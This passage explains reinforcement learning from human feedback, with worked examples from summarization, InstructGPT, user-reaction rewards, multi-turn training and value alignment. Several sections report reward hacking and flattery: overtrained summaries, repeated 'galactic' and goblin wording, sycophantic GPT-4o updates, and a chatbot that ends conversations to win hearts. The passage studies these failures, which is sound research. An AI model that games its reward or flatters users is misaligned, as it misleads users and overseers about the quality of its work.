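Here π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a reply four times as likely and β is 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × log 4, or about 0.7 points. The average of this logarithm over the policy's replies is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

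The penalty also keeps the policy from giving the same high-scoring reply every time. In some experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, raters judged only whether a story continuation was cheerful, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

An exact formula gives the best possible policy for this reward:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The policy multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows with its score. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

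Suppose the starting model has only two possible replies to a prompt, each with a probability of 50%, and the reward model scores them 2 and 1. With β = 0.5, the factors are e⁴ = 54.6 and e² = 7.4, so the better reply rises to 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.4), or 88%. Other values of β give different results:

| β | Probability of the better reply |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% |

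The best policy still gives the worse reply 12% of the time, because always giving the better one would increase the penalty more than the score. Always giving the better reply would earn an average score of 2, minus a penalty of 0.35, which leaves 1.65. Giving it 88% of the time earns an average score of 1.88, minus a penalty of 0.16, which leaves 1.72.

The formula follows from a short proof, which *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) includes. For a single prompt, the average full reward equals

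β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

where the last term is the KL divergence between the policy and π*. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the reward is highest when π equals π*.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the starting model as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence that updates it. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting model. If one reply was a million times less likely than another at the start, then with β = 0.5 it needs a score almost 7 points higher to become equally likely. Training with a sizeable penalty mostly selects among things the model could already write.

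Nobody can calculate π* for real text, because Z is a sum over too many possible replies to compute. Developers instead approximate π* with an optimiser, usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) in the early work. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible reward by sampling a large number of continuations. Their policy's reward was still clearly below that estimate after training on two million continuations, but more training closed most of the gap.

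### Training directly on comparisons

It is also possible to skip the separate reward model, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, demonstrated. They turned the formula for the best policy around, so that the score becomes r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. Z is the same for both replies to a prompt and disappears from the gap between their scores. The Bradley-Terry loss can then be written with the policy's own probabilities in place of scores, where w is the chosen reply and l the rejected one:

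loss = −log σ(β log(π(w | x)/π₀(w | x)) − β log(π(l | x)/π₀(l | x)))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a gap into a probability, as before. If training has doubled the probability of the chosen reply and halved that of the rejected one, β = 0.5 gives a predicted preference of 67%. Training on this loss needs no practice replies and, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, no reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation still requires human comparisons. In a test on Reddit posts, people preferred its summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The largest models in these experiments had 6 billion parameters.

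### Raters who liked copying

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI tested RLHF on a pretrained language model with 774 million parameters. In one task, the model continued excerpts from novels, and raters picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. Raters preferred the model trained on about 5,000 of these choices to the starting model for 88% of the excerpts.

The researchers also trained a policy on a reward that needed no raters, produced by a classifier, a network that had learned from Amazon reviews to distinguish positive text from negative. Raters preferred the policy trained on human choices for 77% of the excerpts. This is fairly direct evidence that human feedback can beat a ready-made reward, although a classifier trained on product reviews may be unreliable on fiction, and the raters came from the same company that had supplied the human choices used in training.

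Summarization went less well, because the model learned from 60,000 human choices to copy. In its summaries, 98% of the sentences for news articles and 71% for Reddit posts came straight from the original text. The raters liked this, and preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts.

Copying usually keeps a summary accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of news articles and found 29 accurate, compared with 19 from a model trained by imitation. They had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. They also suspected that some raters judged accuracy by looking for copied sentences, because checking whether a sentence appears in the article is much faster than checking whether it is true.

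The raters' choices also differed from the researchers'. When choosing the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, two researchers agreed about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a rater agreed only 46% of the time. Random choices would agree 25% of the time. The reward model had therefore learned the raters' preferences, which weren't quite what the researchers wanted.

### A test on Reddit summaries

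OpenAI tried again with more careful raters and larger models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used about 123,000 Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, or "TL;DR". About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. The researchers kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length on the results.

The researchers hired about 80 contractors, trained them on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed those who did worst. Before seeing a post or comparing two summaries of it, the contractors wrote down what they understood from each summary, which helped to reveal ambiguities. On one set of summaries, contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

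Following the steps above, the researchers first trained a model to imitate the Reddit summaries. Raters then made 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries from this model, later versions of it and the original posters. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used PPO to train the policy, with β = 0.05.

To test the result, raters compared each model's summaries with the ones written by the posts' authors. They preferred the summaries from the model trained on human feedback 61% of the time when it had 1.3 billion parameters, and about 70% of the time when it had 6.7 billion. For a model about ten times larger than the smaller of these that had learned only by imitation, the figure was 43%.

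Part of this improvement came from length, because raters tended to prefer longer summaries and the models learned to write close to the length limit. OpenAI estimated that the larger model's win rate would have been 65% instead of 70% if both summaries had been equally long. Length also explained about a third of the difference between the larger model and a model of the same size trained only by imitation.

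A more serious gap in the evidence is that the two kinds of training used data of very different quality. The imitation models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written quickly and for free, while the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid, closely supervised work. If the same raters had spent those hours writing excellent summaries, imitation might have done much better. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this but say they couldn't afford the experiment. So their result is strong evidence that human feedback improved these models, but weaker evidence that good demonstrations couldn't have done the same.

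The improvement carried over to other texts. The comparisons used to train the 6.7-billion-parameter model were all about Reddit posts, but the researchers also had it summarise news articles. Raters gave these summaries an average of 5.25 out of 7, compared with 4.41 for the model that had imitated Reddit summaries. A model trained to imitate news summaries scored 5.40, but its summaries were much longer, at about 300 characters rather than 175. The model seems to have learned something general about summarising from the comparisons.

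### ROUGE against the reward model

The same experiment allows a direct comparison between a written reward and a learned one. For pairs of summaries by the same model, the researchers checked how often ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference, favoured the summary that a rater had chosen, and how often the larger reward model and a second rater did.

| Summaries written by | ROUGE | Reward model | Second rater |
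|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Model trained on human feedback | 50% | 62% | 60% |

ROUGE was only slightly better than a coin toss on the imitation model's summaries, and no better than one on the improved summaries. The reward model also became less accurate, but so did the second rater, which suggests that the choices had become harder. A single reward model agreed with a rater about as often as another person did. (The figure of 60% for the second rater is uncertain by about six points.)

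A measure that can't distinguish good summaries from very good ones is a poor guide once a model has started to improve. The researchers confirmed this by having the imitation model write up to 2,048 summaries of a post and keeping the one with the highest score on each measure. With ROUGE, quality peaked early and at a low level, then fell as the number of summaries grew. Quality rose further and for longer with the reward models. This fits Paulus and colleagues' earlier finding that training on ROUGE can make summaries less readable.

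The reward models also had weaknesses. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher less than two thirds of the time, while other people preferred it 76% of the time. When the researchers added the question "What should I do?" to summaries of posts in which people tell embarrassing stories without asking for advice, a smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher 66% of the time, perhaps because most of the posts it had trained on did ask for advice.

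A model trained hard enough can learn to exploit such mistakes. The researchers weakened the KL penalty step by step while training against an earlier version of the reward model. The summaries improved at first, then got worse even though their predicted quality kept rising. Eventually, people liked the higher-scoring summaries less. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics, the overtrained model wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", included swearing, and ended with "pls". It used nearly the same wording to summarize other posts, including one about a broken fridge.

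ROUGE also fails when a model is optimized too hard for it, but in this experiment the learned reward took more optimization to fail, and the summaries were much better by then.

### Is it harder to learn from comparisons?

A comparison of two outputs contains less information than their rewards, because the rewards show which output is better but can't be worked out from the comparison. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proved that in many cases this doesn't make RLHF fundamentally harder than ordinary reinforcement learning.

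They describe a program that sits between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the human raters. It keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far. Each time the algorithm tries something and asks for its reward, the program follows these steps:

1. It checks whether the remaining reward functions roughly agree on how much better or worse this attempt is than one fixed earlier attempt.
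2. If they agree, it returns that value without asking anyone.
3. If they disagree, it asks for many comparisons between the two attempts and converts the share of votes into a reward. With the Bradley-Terry formula, 73 votes out of 100 mean a reward about 1 point higher than that of the fixed attempt.
4. It then discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

The learning algorithm needs no more practice with a reward learned from human comparisons than with a true reward. The number of questions people must answer depends on how complicated the reward is and how accurate it needs to be, but doesn't grow with the amount of practice. Similarly, in experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people judged only a tiny fraction of what the systems did.

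The proof relies on several assumptions. People's choices must reflect some underlying reward, and this reward must belong to a set of candidates known in advance. The program must also be given the exact rule that turns reward gaps into probabilities, such as the Bradley-Terry formula. A larger gap must always make people noticeably more likely to choose the option with the higher reward. Finally, the learning algorithm must tolerate small errors in the reward, which Wang and colleagues show is easy to arrange.

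When these assumptions fail, comparisons may not be enough to find the best policy. This can happen because people are too consistent. Suppose everybody always prefers an excellent reply to a mediocre one, and a mediocre one to a bad one. One chatbot always gives the mediocre reply, while another gives the excellent one half the time and the bad one the other half. The first chatbot is better if the excellent reply is only slightly better than the mediocre one and the bad reply is much worse, but the second is better if the excellent reply is much better and the bad one only slightly worse. Unanimous votes fit both cases, because they show the order of the replies but not how much better one is than another. If raters were less consistent, the share of votes would show this too.

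Preferences can also be circular. A rater may prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its warmth, and C to A for its brevity. No set of scores can represent this, since A would have to score higher than itself. In such cases, Wang and colleagues look for a policy, possibly a random mixture of policies, that wins at least half the time against any other. This turns training into a game between two copies of the learner, which is harder than the ordinary problem except in some special cases.

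Long tasks are another exception. If raters judge whole episodes, the total rewards can differ by a lot, and the Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that nearly everyone will agree on which is better. Telling a gap of 10 from a gap of 11 would mean telling 99.995% agreement from 99.998%, which takes a huge number of comparisons. In the proof's worst case, the number of comparisons grows exponentially with episode length. The researchers suspect that a better proof could avoid this exponential growth, and the problem is probably smaller for chatbots whose replies differ by only a few points.

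Learning from comparisons worked well in a test where the choices matched the goal exactly. Ziegler and colleagues replaced people with a program that always chose the continuation with the highest score from the Amazon classifier. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, training raised the score nearly as much as it did with direct access to the classifier.

Training with real raters is expensive, and reinforcement learning on language models can be unstable. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their larger policy, though a predefined reward would have required much of the same computation. The failures specific to RLHF in these experiments came from the reward, either because raters liked something the researchers didn't want, such as copying, or because the reward model misjudged text unlike anything the raters had seen. Obtaining a reward that matches what people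 want is therefore harder than optimising it.

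## Why conversational agents depend on human judgement

Many requests to a chatbot lack a standard for judging the reply as clear as those for a summary, which must agree with its original text, or a robot's backflip, which ends with the robot either on its feet or on the floor. Several features of conversation make it hard to write a reward by hand, some more than others.

### What makes a reply hard to score

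Good replies to the same request can differ completely. "Ash", "Admiral" and "Tuesday" are all reasonable names for a grey cat. A written reward can handle this variety if there is a test for correct answers. Thousands of different programs can sort a list correctly, and a test that runs them will accept every one, but there is no such test for cat names.

People also leave much of what they want unsaid. A tenant who writes "make this email to my landlord shorter" probably expects the new version to keep the deadline for fixing the boiler, but doesn't say so. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *CollabLLM* that users sometimes start with only a vague idea of what they need and then refine their request by correcting the replies. A program can't check a reply against requirements that nobody has stated.

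The right balance between brevity and completeness depends on the situation. A cook with a pan on the stove who asks how long to boil an egg wants "seven minutes", while someone writing a cookbook needs to know how the time varies with egg size and altitude. The right balance between goals can also change during a conversation. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) describes training an agent for emotional support with separate rewards for comfort and guidance. A simulated user sets the weight of each reward at every turn, because fixed weights can favour replies that are helpful in general but wrong for the moment.

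Some effects of a reply appear only several turns later. When a tutor simply gives a student the answer to an algebra problem, the student thanks the tutor, and anyone scoring that reply alone would probably rate it highly, but the student then fails the next problem.

The user is often the authority on whether a reply helped. If an agent writes a joke for a colleague's retirement card, only the user signing it knows whether the joke suits the colleague. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that where people judge by taste, a true reward function might not exist. The user's authority has limits, though. A patient can say whether an explanation of a dose was clear, but their satisfaction doesn't show that the dose is correct.

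### Should I confront my sister?

Suppose a user writes, "Should I confront my sister about the money?" The message doesn't reveal whether the sister borrowed the money, inherited it or stole it. "Confront" may mean that the user is furious, or it may just be the word that came to mind. Here are three possible replies:

- "Yes. You deserve honesty, and staying silent will only build resentment."
- "What happened with the money, and what would you like to come out of the conversation?"
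- "Pick a quiet moment and start with the facts: 'I've been worrying about the £2,000, and I'd like us to sort it out.'"

The "yes" is warm and confident, but it takes a side based on almost no information. The question is probably the best of the three, unless the user has already told this story four times today and wants a decision. The script would be useful if the £2,000 in it weren't made up.

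Suppose the user adds, "She borrowed £2,000 for rent in March and she's just booked a holiday." The script becomes the best reply, and asking what happened with the money would frustrate the user. The wording of the replies hasn't changed, so a score based on wording alone would stay the same even though their value has changed.

| A program could check | A rater could judge | Only the user could know |
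|---|---|---|
| How long the reply is | Whether the length suits someone who sounds upset | Whether they had the energy to read it |
| Whether it contains a question | Whether the question is worth asking | Whether they wanted to be asked |
| Whether it names a sum the user never gave | Whether it treats the sister unfairly | What the sister is like |
| Whether the user wrote back | Whether the advice seems sensible | Whether the talk with the sister went well |

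A reward made from the left-hand column would favour short replies that contain a question and no invented figures. It would rule out some bad replies, but it would also give "Why do you care about money?" the highest score. The chatbot that Li and colleagues trained on three formulas similarly tended to end its replies with questions. A language model acting as judge might be able to assess much of the middle column, but it would have learned how from human writing and human judgements.

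OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier.

### InstructGPT

RLHF on language models had mostly dealt with one task at a time, such as summarising, until OpenAI applied it to almost anything a customer might type. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with the pretrained model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. When they asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote more story assignments instead.

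The researchers hired about 40 contractors, choosing them partly for how well they recognised harmful or sensitive text. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website, and the contractors wrote others. Training had three stages:

| Stage | Prompts | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | about 13,000 | A good reply to each prompt |
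| Reward model | about 33,000 | A ranking of four to nine replies to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | No judgements, because the reward model scored the replies |

Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons. Ranking four replies gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so 33,000 prompts can supply several hundred thousand comparisons. The reinforcement learning used PPO and a KL penalty, as in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries.

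Raters preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 received a carefully written prompt with examples of good behaviour. Training the largest model with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. New raters who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as strongly, so its advantage extended beyond the tastes of the 40 people who had supplied that data.

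GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, however, so beating it doesn't show that a developer needs comparisons. Raters also preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time to a model of the same size that had only imitated the contractors' replies. This result is good evidence that the comparisons helped, although the reward model also drew on more prompts and more human work than the imitation model did.

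Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the choice of tasks. Standard collections are weighted towards problems that a program can mark easily, such as classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

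Training on people's preferences made the model worse at some tasks with known answers. Its scores fell on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, and on French-to-English translation. Mixing ordinary next-word prediction into the reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss. With this change, InstructGPT scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but lower on the other three. A stronger KL penalty didn't work as well, because it lowered the reward and still left a gap on the reading tests.

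The reward model also reflected the instructions OpenAI gave its raters. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it, and listed factors such as the size of the cannonball. The researchers suspect this came from telling raters to reward humility about what the model doesn't know.

InstructGPT learned from the judgements of raters who had not written most of the requests and couldn't see where a reply would be used. Ouyang and colleagues concede that a rater may guess wrong about what a customer meant.

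### Learning from users' reactions

A developer can look for signs of a user's opinion in what the user types next. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) put more than 40 chatbots on a website and recorded 14,232 pairs of messages and replies. A program then calculated rewards from how much the user typed, how long they stayed, how positive their words were and how many times they wrote "ha". It also rewarded the chatbot for asking questions and for staying close in meaning to the user's message.

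These rewards fall between written and learned rewards. Their formula is fixed before training and nobody has to rate anything, but most of the scores depend on a real person's reaction.

The researchers trained new chatbots on this record, and 90 paid workers talked to them and rated them on five seven-point scales. The chatbot trained only on positive sentiment scored highest, with 15.4 out of 35. One trained on users' upvotes and downvotes scored 13.0, because people rarely voted. One rewarded for asking questions, which can be measured from the chatbot's text alone, scored 14.7. Each total has a margin of error of about 1.5, so the experiment doesn't establish that training on people's reactions worked better than training on a simple rule.

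People responded more warmly to chatbots trained on the combined reactions, but didn't rate their quality higher than that of the model before reinforcement learning. Jaques and colleagues conclude that their rewards don't fully cover what makes a good conversation. Without the KL penalty, the chatbot asked a question at every turn and filled its replies to the maximum length with lines such as "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting".

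The sentiment of a user's response is an especially poor guide to whether the chatbot helped. A user who has argued with their sister might answer crossly if the chatbot suggests that she may have a point, then be grateful a week later. Polite people write "thanks!" after useless replies. A long conversation could mean that the user is enjoying it or that the chatbot keeps misunderstanding, and a user who leaves might have got the answer or given up. The same reaction can follow good and bad replies, so collecting more reactions won't necessarily show which replies were good.

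### What developers combine in practice

Developers now combine several reward signals. OpenAI said in 2025 that its own were based on whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The company says that the choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behaviour, and that each signal "has its quirks". One signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, contributed to a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days because it flattered people.

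Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that hired raters follow a developer's guidelines and may not share ordinary users' priorities. They therefore added a reward model that predicts whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot will mark a reply with a heart. Users do this for only about one reply in a thousand, but the chatbot has so many users that this still supplied 100,000 examples. Two other reward models, trained on raters' comparisons, scored helpfulness and safety, which Meta weighted at 0.7 and 0.3 respectively.

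The researchers then gave randomly chosen users one of three versions, which differed only in the weight on hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was from about 1.0 to 1.3 hearts per thousand replies, and it was largest in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. The tone became bubblier, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. People tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends happily, so the model learned to end conversations. In the example of the sister, the model would say a cheerful goodbye when it needed to ask a question.

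Developers can reward a model's style separately. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' fondness for goblins to a reward for "Nerdy", a playful personality that ChatGPT users could select. In about three quarters of the datasets that the company checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but two thirds of its mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to replies that didn't use the personality. Nobody had decided that goblins were good, but they appeared in some of the playful answers that scored well.

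The choice of people who give feedback also matters. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined two of OpenAI's reward models, one trained on feedback from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on feedback from experts who knew the company's policies. The researchers trained a language model to write scoring instructions that would lead a judge to make the same choices as each reward model. The instructions for the ordinary users' model rewarded confident answers that accepted the user's premise, and concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" came with them. The instructions for the experts' model rewarded short, accurate answers, with one well-chosen question when something essential was missing. The two groups had also seen different prompts and replies, so their preferences explain only part of the difference.

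In the example of the sister's money, the ordinary users' model would probably score the confident "yes" higher, while the experts' model would probably score the question higher. Averaging their scores wouldn't settle which reply is better, so the developer has to decide how much weight to give each model. Some developers also put their own judgement in writing. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude, and Anthropic says the document plays a crucial role in training.

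### Rating a reply or a whole conversation

InstructGPT's training treated each reply as a complete episode. Such training gives a model little reason to ask questions, because a question usually looks less useful than an answer until the user responds.

*InterMT* (2025), which deals with conversations that mix text and images, distinguishes two ways for raters to judge a longer stretch of conversation. They can read the conversation so far and choose the better next reply, or they can compare two complete conversations. Judging complete conversations captures how well the parts fit together, but each judgement takes longer and doesn't show which reply made the difference.

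When a conversation has a clear outcome, the reward can come at the end. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) trains agents that talk to customers with a reward that is zero until the conversation finishes. Training then has to assign credit to each turn. *UserRL* (2025) tries several methods, including equal credit for every turn and a discounted sum of later rewards. If a three-turn conversation earns 1 at the end and the discount factor is 0.9, the discounted sums are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The first turn therefore gets 0.81 whether it was a question that led to the right answer or a remark that had nothing to do with it.

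Wu and colleagues estimate the value of each reply by simulating what might follow. Another language model plays the user, the conversation continues for a few turns, and the reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

R = task success + judge's score − min(λ × tokens, 1)

Task success measures how close the final result is to a known goal. The judge is a language model that scores how engaging the conversation was, and the last term subtracts λ for each token the user reads or writes. Suppose λ is 0.0002. An assistant that drafts an article at once might need several rounds of corrections and 4,000 tokens. If it gets 0.6 for task success and 0.4 from the judge, its reward is 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0.2. An assistant that first asks who the article is for might need only 2,000 tokens and get 0.7 for each, so its reward would be 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 1.0. A rater who saw only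 the first replies might well have preferred the draft.

In tests with simulated users, the trained model solved 16.5% of a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 11.0% before training and 12.5% when the researchers told the original model to ask questions. On document writing, rewards that accounted for later turns in the conversation worked better than rewards for the immediate reply. The researchers then had 201 people write documents with an AI assistant. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time.

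No human rated anything during this training, which suggests that good conversation doesn't always require human feedback. But the method did need a goal to measure success against. For documents, the goal was a finished Medium article, and the reward included the BLEU score between the result and that article. GPT-4o-mini played the user in the simulations. The talk with the sister has no finished version to compare against, and a simulated user would have to make up the family.

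A reward computed by a program can still work when a conversation has several turns. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) splits problems into pieces and reveals one piece per turn. A program rewards the model for the right answer, or for declining to answer if an essential piece never arrives. This works because each problem has a correct answer, no matter how many turns the user takes to explain the problem.

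Training on single replies can cause trouble with written rewards too. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) looked at problems that a model trained this way got wrong five times in a row, despite being asked to try again between attempts. On nearly 70% of them, it gave the same wrong answer every time. Human judgement doesn't automatically fix this, since most raters have also scored one reply at a time.

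Judging a reply by its later effects makes it harder to tell whether that reply caused them. The paper on emotional support notes that scoring the user's state right after a reply isolates the reply's effect but misses slow changes, while waiting several turns mixes in the influence of later replies. It compromises by simulating a limited number of future turns, as Wu and colleagues do. If a user makes peace with a sister in June, no training method is likely to trace that back to a question in March.

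### Stories, counselling, robots and web pages

Other tasks share these features to different degrees. Summarization is among the easier ones, because the original text limits what a good answer can contain. Robotics can be harder. Metz and colleagues imagine a robot that moves into a new home and has to learn where its owners keep things and which habits annoy them. A factory can't program that in advance, because households want different things. The owners could compare two attempts, as people did for Hopper's backflip, but they could also show the robot what to do or correct it as it works.

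Training on human preferences has often improved models' creative writing, but not always. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* further trained eight models that had learned by imitation, using a reward model based on people's preferences. Six improved on a creative writing test, by about 5 to 9 points out of 100. The other two, both built on the Qwen2.5-7B base model, lost 1 and 4 points. Models trained on mathematics with checkable answers did much worse on combined chat and creative writing tests, so skill at reasoning doesn't by itself make a model good at conversation or stories.

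Too much training on a reward learned from human preferences can make a model's stories worse. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a reward learned from readers' choices between stories. The model's score on a separate writing test rose to 58.9 and then fell to 54.8, while the reward kept rising. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

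The researchers then had a second language model read samples during training and write penalties for habits that the reward model seemed to score highly. With these penalties, the final score was 60.5. They saw the same pattern in counselling, using a reward model trained on the judgements of clinical psychologists, where the penalties raised the final score from 3.37 to 3.80. Training on several turns of conversation with a simulated patient didn't stop the model from exploiting the reward.

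Baldo and colleagues still consider human preferences valuable for such tasks because they contain information that is hard to write down. They point to a finding that psychiatrists agree poorly when rating chatbots' replies, even with shared criteria. But that disagreement is also a problem for human feedback, since a reward model trained on the psychiatrists' choices would inherit it. The best results came from combining human preferences for overall quality with written penalties for specific bad habits.

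Judging images and page designs also takes people. A program can confirm that an image contains a lighthouse, but not that the lighthouse looks lonely, which most people could judge at a glance. But a quick look can miss faults. Sodhi and colleagues examined a reward model that had learned from people's choices between web pages with the same content and different designs. The model scored an attractive page with broken buttons above a plainer page. A developer could add an automated test of every button to the reward and leave raters to judge the page's appearance.

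## Human values as a training target

Choosing the more attractive of two web pages is mostly a matter of taste, but other requests to a chatbot involve honesty, safety or the interests of people outside the conversation. Developers often describe RLHF as a way to align a model with human values on such matters. But a reward model learns only which replies raters preferred, and their preferences can differ from what the user wants, what is good for the user or what is morally right.

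### A message asking for money

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot, "I've lost my rent money betting. Write a message to my mum asking for £500, and say it's for the car." A rater who spends half a minute comparing two drafts, with nothing at stake, might prefer the warmer and more fluent one. The man wants his mother to believe the message, so he may prefer a clumsy draft that sounds like him.

What is good for him is a separate question. He needs to keep his home and stop betting, and another £500 might help him keep his home but make it harder to stop betting. Even if the lie were the only way to prevent his eviction, it might still be wrong, because his mother would be deciding what to do with her own money based on a false story.

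Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the possible targets more finely and finds a problem with each. A system that follows instructions literally may produce results the user didn't want, as happened to King Midas when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. People's actual choices are a poor guide because people choose things that harm them, want to control how others live, and learn to expect little if they have always had little. Better information would correct some of these choices, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt somebody. Aiming at a person's interests avoids most self-harm, but stealing can be in someone's interest. Gabriel therefore favours moral principles, which can leave room for the user's wishes within limits, though people would have to agree on the principles.

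Developers can move RLHF closer to the other targets by changing the instructions they give raters, for example by telling them to consider the mother or to penalise any reply that helps with a lie. The reward model would still learn from the raters' choices, including any based on a misunderstanding of those instructions.

### The argument for learning from judgements

Anthropic researchers expected human feedback to be most useful for judgements that people make easily but can't readily turn into a formula or a program, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Applied to values, the idea becomes an argument with three premises:

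1. People have many values, and how much each one matters depends on the situation.
2. Nobody can list all of them with the correct weights.
3. People can recognise a violation when they see one, even if they couldn't have written the rule beforehand.

The conclusion is that developers should train systems on people's judgements of particular cases.

The first premise is plausible. Frankness matters more than kindness when a friend asks whether a lump needs a doctor, and less when a child shows you a drawing. But if values are this varied, some of them may have no common scale. Someone torn between a career abroad and caring for a parent may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. A reward model gives every reply a number, so it has to rank advice to go above or below advice to stay, or give both the same score. The premise therefore counts against learned rewards as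 well as written ones. The variety can also be exaggerated. Gabriel notes that most people accept health, shelter and relationships as parts of a good life.

An objection to the second premise is that a complete list may be unnecessary, because a few firm limits could rule out the worst behaviour and leave the rest to the user. But even a short rule such as "don't help users harm others" needs interpretation, and it isn't obvious whether it covers the message to the mother. Training on comparisons still requires weights, which developers set less visibly when they choose the raters, the prompts and the mix of data.

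The third premise holds best for violations that are easy to see, such as insults. Bai and colleagues told raters that lying isn't helpful, but the raters often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. In another test, the reward models scored a confident explanation of US presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". The explanation gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win. Bai and colleagues warn that training stops penalising errors once they are too subtle for raters to notice, and they doubt that RLHF is the best way to make models honest.

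Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Gabriel points out that studying what people choose can't settle what they ought to choose, because they could be mistaken, and that somebody must still decide whose judgements to use. Developers could also use judgements of cases to test and revise written principles, without training a reward model on those judgements, though the principles would come from human judgement too. The argument makes a good case for using human judgement somewhere in the process, but a weaker one for using comparisons of replies.

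### Training for helpfulness and harmlessness

Bai and colleagues tried to teach a model to be both helpful and harmless, two values that often conflict. Raters chatted mostly with 52-billion-parameter language models and saw two possible replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply, which the reward model then learned to score lower. The researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

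A reward model trained on only the helpfulness data or only the harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other set. This makes sense, because a good plan for a robbery is more helpful to the robber than a refusal, but also more harmful. Reward models trained on both sets could learn when each value mattered, and larger ones did so more reliably. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, the smallest reward model's accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4%, but the largest model's fell by only 1.5%.

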